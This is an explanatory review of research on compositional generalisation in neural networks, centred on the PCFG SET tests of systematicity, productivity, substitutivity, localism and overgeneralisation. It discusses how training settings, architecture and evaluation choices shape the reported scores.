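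Vegner and colleagues apply the same scale to SCAN. They suspect that its random split tests only the weak level, while the "jump" split is meant to test the strong level, though without nested sentences.

By this standard the PCFG SET test is not very demanding. In training, the models see "swap" applied to the results of other functions and other functions applied to the result of "repeat", so only the combination of the two is new. The test therefore seems to require quasi-systematicity at most, as do most inputs in the ordinary test. Yet the models scored 20 to 29 percentage points lower on the held-out pairs than on the ordinary test. Hadley's levels are too coarse to capture this difference, because they depend on the positions in which a word has appeared but not on the words next to it.

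Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed a different scale, from 0 to 5. At level 0 nothing is new. At level 1 the whole formula is new, but each part has appeared before in the same position. At level 2 a known part appears in a new position, and at level 3 a part is itself new. Level 4 tests a new degree of nesting, which Hupkes and colleagues would count as productivity, and level 5 combines new parts with new nesting.

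They also reported a network that met Hadley's strong standard. It learned to convert logical formulas of the form "if A then B" into "not A, or B", and back. They removed every formula with the symbol s to the left of a connective, which left 168 of 288 for training. The network converted all 288 correctly from each of five sets of starting weights. In a harder test, for level 3, they trained it on only the 126 formulas without s, and it converted the other 162 correctly.

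However, a separate network supplied the vector for s, which encoded the fact that s was a proposition, like p, q and r. Niklasson and van Gelder defended this by saying that nobody could use a new word such as "zork" properly without at least knowing whether it was a noun or a verb. That seems reasonable, but the network may then have succeeded because s resembled symbols it had been trained on. High scores on a demanding level can therefore come from similarity as well as from rules.

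Both scales also depend on knowing what the learner's parts are. "Swap repeat" is only a new combination (level 1) if a model's parts are single functions, but it is an entirely new part (level 3) if they are pairs of functions, much as "zork" is to a person seeing it for the first time.

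## Productivity: longer sequences, and the effect of training settings

Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any seen in training. The idea comes from the observation that people have finite memories but never seem to run out of new sentences. Chomsky popularised this view of language and traced it to Wilhelm von Humboldt's remark that language makes infinite use of finite means.

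Productivity is more controversial than systematicity because of the word "infinite". Hupkes and colleagues cite the linguists Pullum and Scholz (2010), who argue that nobody can prove that a natural language contains infinitely many sentences. The argument that English has no longest sentence, since one can always add "and" and another clause, depends on the disputed claim that the rule for "and" holds at every length, including lengths no speaker could reach in a lifetime.

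PCFG SET avoids the problem because its designers wrote the grammar and know that it generates infinitely many inputs. Their test also requires a model to handle only inputs somewhat longer than those it has seen, not inputs of unlimited length.

### Nine functions or more

Hupkes et al. trained models on about 81,000 inputs with up to eight functions and tested them on about 11,000 inputs with at least nine. The figures below for the longest outputs come from *The Devil is in the Detail*.

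| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 to 8, average 4.3 | 9 to 35, average 11.5 |
| Input length | 3 to 53, average 16.3 | 14 to 71, average 32.9 |
| Depth of nesting | 1 to 8, average 3.9 | 4 to 17, average 8.2 |
| Longest output | 200 symbols | 736 symbols |

Of these properties, only the number of functions separates the two sets completely. For example, a test input with nine functions and few string symbols can be shorter than the average training input. Vegner and colleagues judge that the split requires at least quasi-systematicity on Hadley's scale, and perhaps strong systematicity in some cases.

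LSTMS2S scored 0.30, ConvS2S 0.31 and the Transformer 0.50. These scores are 62%, 64% and 46% lower than those on the ordinary test, and the drops are roughly twice as large as those on the systematicity test.

### Unseen length or plain difficulty

A model can score low on long inputs even if it can extrapolate to unseen lengths, because more functions mean more chances to make a mistake and a greater chance that the input includes a hard function such as "repeat". If a model gets each function right with a fixed probability, independently of the others, its ordinary accuracy on inputs averaging 5.1 functions can be used to roughly predict its accuracy on inputs averaging 11.5. The predictions are 0.59 for LSTMS2S, 0.69 for ConvS2S and 0.83 for the Transformer, so a good part of the drop would occur even if unseen length caused no errors.

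To separate the two, Hupkes et al. compared these models with models trained on the ordinary data, which includes long inputs. About 12% of the examples in the dataset have nine or more functions, so the ordinary training set contains some 10,000 of them. Both groups of models had about the same amount of training data, and an input with twelve functions is about equally hard for both. Any difference in accuracy at a given number of functions should therefore come from whether the models saw long examples in training.

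The Transformer did worse without the long examples at every number of functions. LSTMS2S and ConvS2S scored about the same either way.

Hupkes et al. conclude that all three models struggle to generalise to longer sequences, partly because accuracy was also lower at almost every input length and depth. Comparing inputs by length or depth is less fair than comparing them by number of functions. An input of 20 words and symbols in the productivity test has at least nine functions, while an ordinary input of that length has about five or six, so the productivity inputs are harder for reasons unrelated to training. On the fairer comparison, only the Transformer is clearly less accurate when long sequences are left out of training, although it had the best score. LSTMS2S and ConvS2S did about as poorly on long instructions even after training on thousands of them.

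On the productivity test, these two models were also as inaccurate on inputs of 20 words and symbols as on inputs of 50. Hupkes et al. take this to mean that slightly longer sequences are as challenging as extremely long ones. But the training data includes inputs of both lengths, so the difficulty seems more likely to come from the number of functions than from length itself.

### Ending the output too soon

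Some errors could have a more trivial cause. A sequence-to-sequence model ends its output with a special symbol, and a model trained only on shorter outputs may produce that symbol too soon, as Lake and Baroni's networks did on SCAN. Hupkes et al. therefore counted the wrong outputs that were contained in the correct one, as C B A is contained in C B A C B A. These made up 22% of the errors for LSTMS2S, 6% for ConvS2S and 8% for the Transformer, so ending too soon is a real problem but not the main reason for the low scores.

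The count probably understates the problem because it excludes outputs that end too soon and also contain a wrong symbol. Learning when to stop may also interfere with learning the rest of the task. In experiments on SCAN by Newman and colleagues (2020), networks given the correct output length at test time usually did better if they had been trained without an end symbol.

### Longer training, shared layers and relative positions

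*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) is the strongest challenge to treating these scores as limits of an architecture. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber suspected that researchers were testing Transformers with settings borrowed from machine translation, which might not suit these tasks. They retrained Transformers on the same two splits, five times per setting, and got much higher sequence accuracy.

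| Transformer | Productivity | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Hupkes and colleagues | 50% | 72% |
| Longer training | 65% | 87% |
| Longer training, shared layers | 78% | 93% |
| Longer training, shared layers, relative positions | 85% | 96% |

Longer training here means about 237 epochs instead of 25. It helps partly because accuracy on the held-out inputs keeps rising long after a model seems to have finished learning. On PCFG SET's held-out inputs, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) fell, rose and then fell again, while accuracy rose throughout. Stopping when the loss began to rise would therefore have ended training too soon.

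Csordás and colleagues credit the first gain "simply" to the extra epochs, but their results show that other settings mattered too. A Transformer adds a vector for each symbol to a vector for its position, so the relative size of the two affects how well it can use either. With the scaling built into the software Hupkes et al. used, longer training averaged only 47% on productivity, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Making the position vectors smaller raised this to 65%. The learning rate also differed from the original, so the exact contribution of the extra epochs is unknown.

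A Transformer with shared layers, called a Universal Transformer, uses the same weights in every layer, while a standard Transformer has separate weights for each. If early layers tend to carry out the innermost functions and later layers the outer ones, each layer of a standard Transformer learns only the functions that occurred at its stage during training, and the network must learn "swap" separately in each layer that might need it. With shared weights, whatever the network learns about "swap" is available in every layer. This explanation fits the results well, since the network with shared layers did better with 7.9 million parameters than the standard one with 44.7 million.

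Sharing layers does not give a network more steps for longer inputs, however. These networks had six encoder layers and six decoder layers whether the input had two functions or thirty. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) varied the number of passes through the shared layers, and its networks were almost perfect at addition and copying on inputs ten symbols longer than any in training. But in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), looped Transformers that had learned nested expressions of depth one and two did not generalise exactly to deeper ones, while a much more constrained design did.

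Relative positions help for a different reason. The original Transformer used absolute positions, so if no training output reached 300 symbols, it never used its code for "300th symbol" in training. A relative code describes the distance between two symbols, such as "three to the left", which means the same thing anywhere in a sequence. It should also help a model decide when to stop, because the decision no longer depends on the positions where training outputs ended.

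Csordás and colleagues trained a Transformer with shared layers on SCAN commands with outputs of up to 26 actions. On longer outputs, it scored 21% with absolute position encodings and 100% with relative ones. When they lowered the training limit to 22 actions, the score with relative encodings was only 20%. The lower limit removes whole types of command from training, so 80% of the test commands involve a combination the network has never seen. A test of length can easily become a test of systematicity as well.

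On PCFG SET's productivity split, relative positions worked only when combined with shared layers. Without shared layers, accuracy sometimes fell to zero during training and never recovered, so relative positions alone have no score.

### Why ordinary scores hid the differences

The improvements were hard to find because they barely showed on ordinary data. The standard Transformer's ordinary accuracy on PCFG SET rose from 92% in the original experiments to 96% with longer training, while its productivity score rose from 50% to 65%. On COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas, three ways of scaling the vectors all reached 100% accuracy on ordinary validation data but 62%, 78% and 80% on the held-out split.

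One would expect this if several different solutions fit the training distribution. A network that has learned "swap" in general and one that can use it only in familiar contexts both do well on familiar inputs. Once both score near 100% on validation, the score hardly distinguishes them.

Yet researchers commonly use validation scores to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. The original COGS experiments stopped training after several checks without improvement, and their Transformer scored 35% on the held-out split. Csordás and colleagues turned off this rule in the original code, changed nothing else, and got 65%. Hupkes et al. also used validation data to pick the best version of each model, but nobody has measured how much this lowered their scores on PCFG SET.

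Csordás and colleagues had to study the held-out test data to discover this, and they reported the best scaling method for each design. Choosing settings by their test results tends to inflate scores. The effect is probably small for the networks with shared layers, whose productivity scores differed by only two points between scaling methods, but the comparison with the original 50% is still somewhat unequal.

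Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*. They started from a very small two-layer Transformer that scored 17% on productivity and 43% on systematicity. Adding relative positions and a mechanism for copying symbols directly from the input, which suits a task whose outputs consist entirely of input symbols, raised the scores to 34% and 53%. With six larger layers the scores were 53% and 75%, and sharing the weights of those layers raised them to 63% and 83%.

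Ontañón and colleagues also tried a kind of relative position that only adjusts how strongly symbols attend to each other at each distance, and productivity accuracy fell from 17% to 4%. Yet a closely related method was among the best in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), which compared five options for encoding position on ten tasks, including the PCFG SET length split. The other leading option was to use no position codes, which can work in a decoder-only Transformer because each symbol attends only to itself and earlier ones, so order still makes a difference. The 2023 networks were far larger and had no separate encoder, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. In most of the tasks, all five options were again near-perfect on familiar lengths and differed only on longer ones.

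### Solving one function at a time

Instead of changing the network, one can change what it has to produce. In *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Ruiz, Ainslie and Ontañón trained a Transformer to carry out only the rightmost function of an instruction and write out the rest unchanged. They then gave it its own output as the next input, until it produced a marker for the end. For "reverse repeat copy A B C", the successive outputs should be:

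1. reverse repeat A B C
2. reverse A B C A B C
3. C B A C B A

They trained the stepwise and ordinary versions for the same number of training steps.

| Transformer | Productivity | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 34.2% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary decoding, relative positions | 65.1% | 85.7% |
| Iterative decoding | 45.7% | 82.9% |
| Iterative decoding, relative positions | 91.9% | 97.0% |
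| Iterative decoding, relative positions, copying mechanism | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Iterative decoding alone barely improved productivity, because one mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong. It became very effective once relative positions made the individual steps reliable.

These scores are higher than those in *The Devil is in the Detail*, but the task was easier. The researchers supplied the intermediate steps, so the network didn't have to discover that an instruction consists of separate functions or that it should start with the innermost one. Working step by step also makes the test inputs more like the training data. An instruction with twelve functions exceeds the training maximum of eight only during the first four steps. Similarly, given "swap repeat A B C", the network carries out "repeat" while copying "swap", so it never has to compute the held-out pair in a single step.

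Ruiz and colleagues found the same dependence on the chosen steps in another task, listing every pairing of some numbers with some letters. They trained networks on up to five of each. A network that had learned to write all the pairings of one number per step could handle a sixth number (89%) but not a sixth letter (0%). One that had learned to write a single pairing per step could handle both. The networks had learned to repeat only the step the researchers had defined. On a dataset of questions and database queries, where the steps had no natural order, iterative decoding did slightly worse than ordinary decoding (32.5% against 37.1%).

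### Later scores on PCFG SET

*Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports the highest scores on both splits, 100%. Its system combines a neural parser, which arranges the input into a tree, with a component that finds a small program for each word. The system is not given intermediate steps. When its tree and programs produce a wrong answer in training, it searches for small changes to them that would give the right one, then learns from the corrected version.

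A perfect score shows that the training data contains enough information to work out the whole system, even without any examples of nine functions. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose networks, because the model's design already assumes that each word has a meaning of its own and that meanings combine along a tree. Ontañón and colleagues had remarked that specialised models can easily get good results on PCFG SET. Such models can also be too specialised. An earlier one with a built-in symbolic stack got 100% on SCAN but about 0% on PCFG SET, because its stack operations couldn't represent functions with two arguments.

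No newer results on these two splits seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and nobody seems to have published results for a current large language model on them. Research has largely moved to other datasets. For instance, the four "standard" benchmarks in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) include SCAN and COGS but not PCFG SET. The closest test of language models is in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), which used PCFG SET's functions to generate puzzles. The models had to work out each transformation from a few example inputs and outputs, rather than follow a written instruction. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) credits large language models with "impressive productivity", but bases this on other evidence.

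A current model might well do far better than the networks of 2019, but its score would be hard to interpret. Its training data includes a great deal of computer code, so nobody could easily guarantee that the data contained no examples of nine nested string operations.

### What a score can be a property of

Architecture explains some of the variation in these scores. With equally long training, sharing weights across layers raised productivity accuracy by 13 points. But changing the training recipe raised a standard Transformer's accuracy by 15 points, and on COGS the choice of rule for selecting a model made a difference of 30 points. A score on a held-out split therefore depends on the architecture, the training recipe and the selection rule together.

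Even that may be too general, because Ontañón and colleagues could not reproduce some of their own results when they rewrote the Transformer in different software, until they matched details such as the initial weights and the placement of a normalisation step. The small standard deviations on the original productivity test, 0.01 to 0.02, do not measure how much different training settings would change the result.

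The original ranking is uncertain for the same reason. The Transformer led the other two models by about 20 points on productivity, not much more than it later gained from better training settings. The settings for LSTMS2S and ConvS2S have not been tuned in the same way, so their best possible scores are unknown.

The 85% score shows that a Transformer with shared layers can learn to handle most of the longer instructions, whereas the original 50% showed only that one way of training a Transformer had not achieved this. Showing that an architecture can't do something would take a mathematical argument or a thorough search through training settings, and the search needs a sensible way to compare settings. Csordás and colleagues recommend a separate validation set for generalisation, easier than the test set but still unlike the training data. This would be simple for productivity, because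 researchers could choose their settings on inputs with nine or ten functions and keep the longer ones for the final test.

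## Substitutivity and localism: giving equal meanings equal treatment

The systematicity and productivity tests count correct answers, but a model can also make errors by consistently applying a wrong rule. Suppose a model has learned that "swap" exchanges the first two symbols of a string, instead of the first and last. If it applies this rule wherever "swap" or a synonym of it occurs, it is composing properly with a wrong meaning for one word, but sequence accuracy does not measure this consistency.

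For substitutivity and localism, Hupkes and colleagues therefore used a different measure, the consistency score. They gave a model pairs of inputs with the same meaning and calculated the share of pairs for which the two outputs matched in every symbol, whether or not they were correct.

Consistency depends partly on accuracy, though, because each PCFG SET instruction has only one correct output, so two correct answers always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly points out that two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. A high consistency score may therefore reflect little more than high accuracy.

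High accuracy on one wording does not guarantee consistency across several. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to questions with their answers to logical reformulations, such as double negations. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the 350 families of reformulated questions. Enabling its reasoning mode raised consistency to 85.4%.

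### Why synonyms should be interchangeable

Substitutivity follows from the equation for compositionality. If a′ is a synonym of a, then m(a′) = m(a), and so

m(F(a′, b)) = G(m(a′), m(b)) = G(m(a), m(b)) = m(F(a, b)).

Replacing a part by a synonym therefore leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged.

Reports of people's beliefs seem to break this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the example of "biblioklept", a synonym of "book thief". It seems that Carla could believe that biblioklepts steal without believing that book thieves steal, although the two reports of her beliefs differ only in that word. Some philosophers reply that natural languages have no true synonyms, which saves the principle but means it rules nothing out. Others hold that the two reports have the same truth conditions and differ only in what they suggest to a listener, or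 that "believe" adds a hidden, context-dependent element.

Hupkes and colleagues set these cases aside. PCFG SET has no verbs of belief, and they could create perfect synonyms in it by giving two words the same definition. They wanted to know when a network would learn to treat two words as synonyms.

### Two ways to meet a synonym

They chose four functions, "swap", "repeat", "append" and "remove_second", and gave each a synonym, such as "swap_syn". They then trained models under two conditions.

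In the first condition, Hupkes et al. replaced a random half of each function's occurrences with its synonym and left the outputs unchanged. The two words were then equally common and appeared in the same kinds of context, so a model could learn that they were alike from those contexts as well as from their effects on the output.

In the second, the synonym appeared only in inputs with no other function, such as "swap_syn A B C". These made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 85 inputs, while "swap" still appeared in all kinds of instructions. To treat "reverse swap_syn A B C" like "reverse swap A B C", a model had to work out from these few short examples how the synonym would behave in longer instructions.

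| Consistency score | LSTMS2S | ConvS2S | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms equally distributed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Synonyms only in single-function inputs | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The second condition resembles the "jump" split of SCAN and seems to require strong systematicity on Hadley's scale, because the synonym appears in positions it never occupied in training. Yet all three models performed far better than the SCAN networks. One likely reason is that they were trained on each new word with many different strings, whereas "jump" was a single command repeated many times. They could also rely on a familiar word with exactly the same effect, which "jump" lacked.

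Hupkes and colleagues also measured the distance between each word's vector and its synonym's, where 0 means that the vectors point in the same direction and 1 means that they are at right angles. In the first condition, the average distance was 0.36 for LSTMS2S, 0.14 for ConvS2S and 0.08 for the Transformer, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 between different functions. The synonyms' vectors were therefore almost together in ConvS2S and the Transformer but further apart in LSTMS2S, even though the words occurred in identical contexts.

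These distances do not predict behaviour well, however. In the second condition they were 0.33, 0.48 and 0.37. LSTMS2S's consistency had fallen by 20 points, although its distance had hardly changed. The Transformer was far more consistent than LSTMS2S even though its synonyms were slightly further apart, presumably because a network's later layers also affect whether it treats two words alike.

*The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) later applied the synonym test to translation, with pairs such as "aubergine" and "eggplant".

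### Agreement on wrong answers

A model can pass the synonym test without detecting that any two words are synonyms. If it correctly learns "swap" and "swap_syn" as two unrelated words, its outputs will match. The test therefore mixes two abilities: learning a new word from a few examples and detecting that it means the same as an old one.

To test whether a model treats two synonyms as the same word, Hupkes and colleagues looked at its mistakes. Each instruction has one correct output but many wrong ones. A ten-symbol output drawn from 520 symbols can have exactly one wrong symbol in 5,190 ways. Two unrelated mistakes will rarely match, so a model that makes the same mistake with both words is probably treating them as the same word.

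They broke down the scores for the second condition as follows.

| Share of pairs | LSTMS2S | ConvS2S | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs correct | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Outputs identical but wrong | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Identical outputs among incorrect pairs | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The last row roughly follows from the other two. The Transformer got both outputs right in 0.84 of pairs, which leaves 0.16 with at least one error. Its outputs were identical but wrong in 0.05 of pairs, and 0.05 / 0.16 is about 0.31. Rounding could explain the difference from 0.34, since 0.054 / 0.157, for example, is 0.34.

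Most of the agreement was therefore on correct answers. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that none of the models treated the words as true synonyms, although the Transformer came closest. They also suggested that LSTMS2S was better than ConvS2S at recognising synonyms, while ConvS2S was better at learning a word from few examples. The scores do not clearly show this advantage for ConvS2S, since both models got 53% of pairs entirely right.

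Agreement on errors is better evidence than agreement on correct answers, but it still depends on how well a model has learned the new word, which looking at errors was meant to set aside. A pair counts as incorrect even if only one output is wrong, and such a pair can never agree, so a model that has not learned the new word well will get a low score. Counting only the inputs that a model gets wrong with the familiar word would help. If the Transformer got 8% of inputs wrong with the familiar word, as on the ordinary test, it repeated the same mistake with the synonym in 0.05 / 0.08, or roughly 60%, of those cases.

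The score can also be too high. A model may have learned "swap" and "swap_syn" separately and correctly, then make the same mistake both times in another part of the instruction. Its outputs will be identical and wrong for a reason unrelated to synonyms.

Hupkes and colleagues gave no such breakdown for the first condition, but one can estimate a minimum. Suppose ConvS2S was correct on 85% of inputs, as on the ordinary test. Then both outputs were correct in at most 85% of pairs. Since its consistency was 95%, the outputs must have been identical but wrong in at least 10% of pairs, which is two-thirds of the remaining 15%. The same calculation gives at least three-quarters for the Transformer, but only about 5% for LSTMS2S, too low to be informative. So when synonyms were equally common, ConvS2S and the Transformer probably did treat them as nearly the same word, even when their outputs were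 wrong.

### Local and global composition

Substitutivity applies to phrases as well as words. Replacing (2 + 3) with 5 does not change the value of 14 − (2 + 3), because subtraction depends only on the value in the brackets, not on how that value was calculated.

Under local composition, the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and the rule that joins them. Arithmetic works this way. Under global composition, the meaning can also depend on how those parts are built, down to single words, so two phrases with the same meaning can contribute differently to a larger expression.

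An example discussed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947 shows why somebody might want the global version. Suppose the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. All tautologies, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", then have the same meaning, because they are true in every situation. If composition is local, "Peter thinks that X" and "Peter thinks that Y" must mean the same for any two tautologies X and Y. But Peter may recognise a simple tautology and not a complicated one. Global composition avoids the problem because X and Y have different structures. It could also treat "biblioklept" and "book thief" differently, since only the second has parts, but it could not distinguish two single words with the same meaning.

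Linguists nevertheless tend to work with immediate parts, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. On this approach, if "the kitten ate the treat" and "the treat was eaten by the kitten" mean the same, no later step in working out a larger meaning can depend on which noun was the subject. Whether a language counts as local also depends on how one describes its syntax. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) shows that splitting a non-local language's words or rules into separate versions for different contexts can make it local.

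PCFG SET composes meanings locally, as arithmetic does. "Reverse" does the same thing to the string A B A B whether that string appears in the input or results from "repeat A B". Since the meaning of a phrase is itself a string, replacing the phrase with its meaning gives another valid instruction. Hupkes and colleagues used such replacements to test whether the models also composed locally.

### Working through an instruction in steps

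They first gave a model a complete instruction and recorded its answer. Then they made the same model work through the instruction from the inside, replacing each phrase with the model's own output for it. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", the steps should be:

1. "prepend B , A" gives A B, which leaves "echo append C , A B".
2. "append C , A B" gives C A B, which leaves "echo C A B".
3. "echo C A B" gives C A B B.

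The model is consistent if it also answers C A B B when it sees the whole instruction at once. The steps don't have to be correct. If the model wrongly gives B A in the first step and makes no other mistake, its stepwise answer is C B A A, and it still passes if its direct answer is also C B A A.

Instructions from the ordinary test set needed five steps on average. The consistency scores were 0.46 for LSTMS2S, 0.59 for ConvS2S and 0.54 for the Transformer. ConvS2S's lead over the other two was statistically significant. Hupkes and colleagues had expected it to do well because its filters combine neighbouring symbols.

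The scores are surprisingly low, given that the models did well on whole instructions and that breaking a problem into easier pieces usually helps. The Transformer's direct answers were correct for 92% of the ordinary test set, so its consistency would also have been 0.92 if working in steps had always given the right answer. Its consistency was only 0.54, so for at least 38% of inputs the direct answer must have been correct and the stepwise answer wrong. The corresponding minimum is 33% for LSTMS2S and 26% for ConvS2S.

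### Strings of more than five symbols

To find out why, Hupkes and colleagues examined 300 instructions, 100 for each type of model, in which the model had made at least one mistake in the stepwise version. The most common mistakes occurred when a function had to act on a string of more than five symbols. A model might, for example, give the right answer, E E D C B A, for

reverse echo A B C D E

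but fail on

reverse A B C D E E

even though the second is just the first with "echo" already carried out. The model had never seen an input string that long, because PCFG SET limits them to five symbols.

The model writes E E D C B A for the first instruction, so it can produce that sequence. Hupkes and colleagues inferred that it does not do so by applying "echo" and then "reverse". They suggested that it applies the two as a single chunk, which is also how they explained the low systematicity scores.

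They then tested each function by itself on strings of increasing length. All the models were nearly perfect up to five symbols. Beyond that, they differed:

- LSTMS2S fell to zero at six symbols in every run.
- The Transformer declined more gradually and reached zero only beyond nine symbols.
- ConvS2S still gave some correct answers at 12 or 13 symbols, except on "reverse", where it was close to zero at six.

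Lengthening an argument that the function discards, such as the first argument of "remove_first", did not hurt any model's performance. The models could apparently skip long strings, so they seem to have trouble only with reproducing them.

Hupkes and colleagues argued that a model with a general rule for "copy" should get worse gradually as strings grow, for practical reasons, whereas a model with a separate procedure for each length should fail abruptly at length six. By this standard, LSTMS2S had not learned general versions of the functions, while ConvS2S and the Transformer might have learned them but had difficulty processing long strings.

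These results also suggest that the localism scores may reflect how well each model handles long strings. ConvS2S coped with the longest strings and had the highest consistency, followed on both measures by the Transformer and then LSTMS2S. Working in steps produces long strings, so a model that can handle longer strings will complete more of the steps correctly, however it composes. With only three models, the matching order could be a coincidence, but it weakens the case for attributing ConvS2S's higher consistency to local composition.

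### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

A model that skips the intermediate steps may still understand them. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of 5 + 3 − 3. Most adults see that the answer is 5 without computing 8. *Understanding arithmetic concepts* lists this principle, a + b − b = a, among those that children need to understand to become proficient at arithmetic. According to *Young children's use of derived fact strategies for addition and subtraction*, most studies suggest that children do not usually rely on it until about the age of ten, although some younger children use it effectively. In people, this shortcut can be a sign of understanding how addition and subtraction are related.

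But a person who takes the shortcut can still work out 8 − 3 when asked. The models often could not do the equivalent, and failed on "reverse A B C D E E". This failure is the better argument against them, and it is why Hupkes and colleagues doubted that the models represented the functions consistently.

But the comparison is not quite fair, because 8 − 3 is a familiar kind of problem and a string of six symbols was new to the models. Imagine a child who has only seen numbers written with a single digit. She could work out 5 + 8 − 9 on her fingers, one operation at a time, getting thirteen and then 4. If somebody then showed her "13 − 9", she might fail because she had never seen a two-digit number. Her answers would be inconsistent even though she had composed the operations as the localism test requires.

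A network could be in the same position. If it carries out "echo" and then "reverse" internally, it passes the intermediate result along as vectors, whereas the stepwise version makes it read that result as a string of input symbols. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the correct outputs in this test resemble those in training, so the models' failures can't come from having to write unusual outputs. That is true, but the inputs are unusual because they contain an unbroken run of six string symbols, which didn't occur in training. The position of the sixth symbol isn't new, since training inputs had up to 71 words and symbols.

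So the low scores show that the models failed to treat "echo A B C D E" and "A B C D E E" as equivalent, but not that they computed "reverse echo A B C D E" without first computing "echo A B C D E". A fairer test would use only instructions whose intermediate results have five symbols or fewer, like the worked example above. If the scores remained low, the case for chunking would be much stronger. One could also train the models on longer strings.

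*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) goes further and drops localism as a criterion. It argues that global composition also satisfies the principle of compositionality, so a test for localism can detect only one way of composing. This goes a little too far for a local language such as PCFG SET, because a model that gives different answers to equivalent instructions must get at least one wrong. But the argument is a good reason not to read a score of 0.54 as "54% compositional".

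Researchers have since used the same kind of replacement on large language models, mostly with more familiar inputs. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) gave versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 arithmetic problems such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), then replaced one bracket with the model's own answer. Even the best models were consistent less than half the time. These models are old, but the method avoids much of the problem with PCFG SET. The replacement is usually an ordinary number, although division can produce awkward decimals.

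Chen and colleagues also changed the scoring to count a pair as consistent only if the model solved the bracket correctly. Suppose a model calculates 2 × 3 as 5, and so answers 8 to both (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) and 5 + (6 / 2). Hupkes and colleagues would count this as consistent, because the answer stays the same when 2 × 3 is replaced with the model's own result. Chen and colleagues would count it as inconsistent, because the correct answers are 9 and 8. The first method is better for finding out how a model composes, and the second for deciding whether to trust its reasoning.

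A consistency score that ignores correctness also has the practical advantage of needing no answer key. *Operadic consistency* (2026) uses such a score to look for reasoning failures. It compares a language model's direct answer to a two-part question with the answer the model reaches by solving the first part and inserting the result into the second.

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence about whether it computes the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025) studied two-step tasks such as finding the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one. They converted a model's internal state at each layer into words to see whether the intermediate answer appeared. In a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the English opposite usually appeared before the Spanish word. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a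 film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared (r² = 0.22), so the model could reach correct answers either way.

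## Overgeneralisation: applying a rule to its exceptions

Young children often say "went" correctly for a while and then start saying "goed" some of the time. They do not hear "goed" from their parents, so they can't be imitating anybody. They seem to be applying the English past-tense rule, which adds "-ed", to a verb that is an exception to it.

Overgeneralisation is the fifth property that Hupkes and colleagues test. Their other four tests examine a network after training. This one follows the network during training, because a trained network's correct answer to an exception doesn't show whether it has also learned the rule. If the network gives the rule-based answer at some point during training, even though the training data contradicts it, they infer that the network has learned the rule.

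Psychologists once drew the same inference about children from errors like "goed". The inference became controversial when Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that made such errors without containing any explicit rule. The main objection to the overgeneralisation test comes from the resulting past-tense debate.

### Four pairs with altered meanings

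PCFG SET has no exceptions, so Hupkes and colleagues added some. They chose four pairs of functions and gave each pair a new meaning wherever its two functions occurred together in the training data.

| Input | Rule-based output | Output in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| reverse echo A B C | C C B A | A B C C |
| prepend remove_first A , B , C | C B | A B |
| echo remove_first A , B C | B C C | A B C |
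| prepend reverse A B , C | C B A | A B B |

In the first example, "echo" normally turns A B C into A B C C, and "reverse" turns that into C C B A. The altered output is A B C C, the normal output of "echo copy A B C". All the training examples of "reverse echo" follow the altered meaning, so the answer C C B A conflicts with every example of that pair in the training data.

In the main experiment, the exception rate was 0.1% of the number of times the rarer function of the pair occurs. An average function occurs about 44,000 times in the ordinary training set, so this gives roughly 40 examples of each altered pair.

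Hupkes et al. measured the share of exceptions for which a model gave the rule-based output during training. The highest share a model reached is its overgeneralisation peak. The average peaks were 0.68 for LSTMS2S, 0.79 for ConvS2S and 0.88 for the Transformer.

The ranking is less certain than it looks, partly because the standard deviations, from 0.04 to 0.07, are the largest of the five tests. Each peak is also a sequence accuracy, so it partly depends on the model's overall accuracy. Dividing each peak by the model's ordinary accuracy gives 0.86, 0.93 and 0.96, which halves the gap between LSTMS2S and the Transformer. This correction is rough because the models were still learning when they reached their peaks.

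### How many examples an exception needs

Hupkes and colleagues also varied the exception rate and plotted how often each model gave the rule-based output, the altered output or something else as training went on.

| Exception rate | Rough number of examples per pair | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4 | LSTMS2S and the Transformer kept to the rule even after training had converged; ConvS2S learned some exceptions |
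| 0.05% and 0.1% | 20 and 40 | All three overgeneralised at first; ConvS2S and the Transformer then gradually switched to the altered outputs |
| 0.5% | 200 | All three learned the exceptions with hardly any overgeneralisation |

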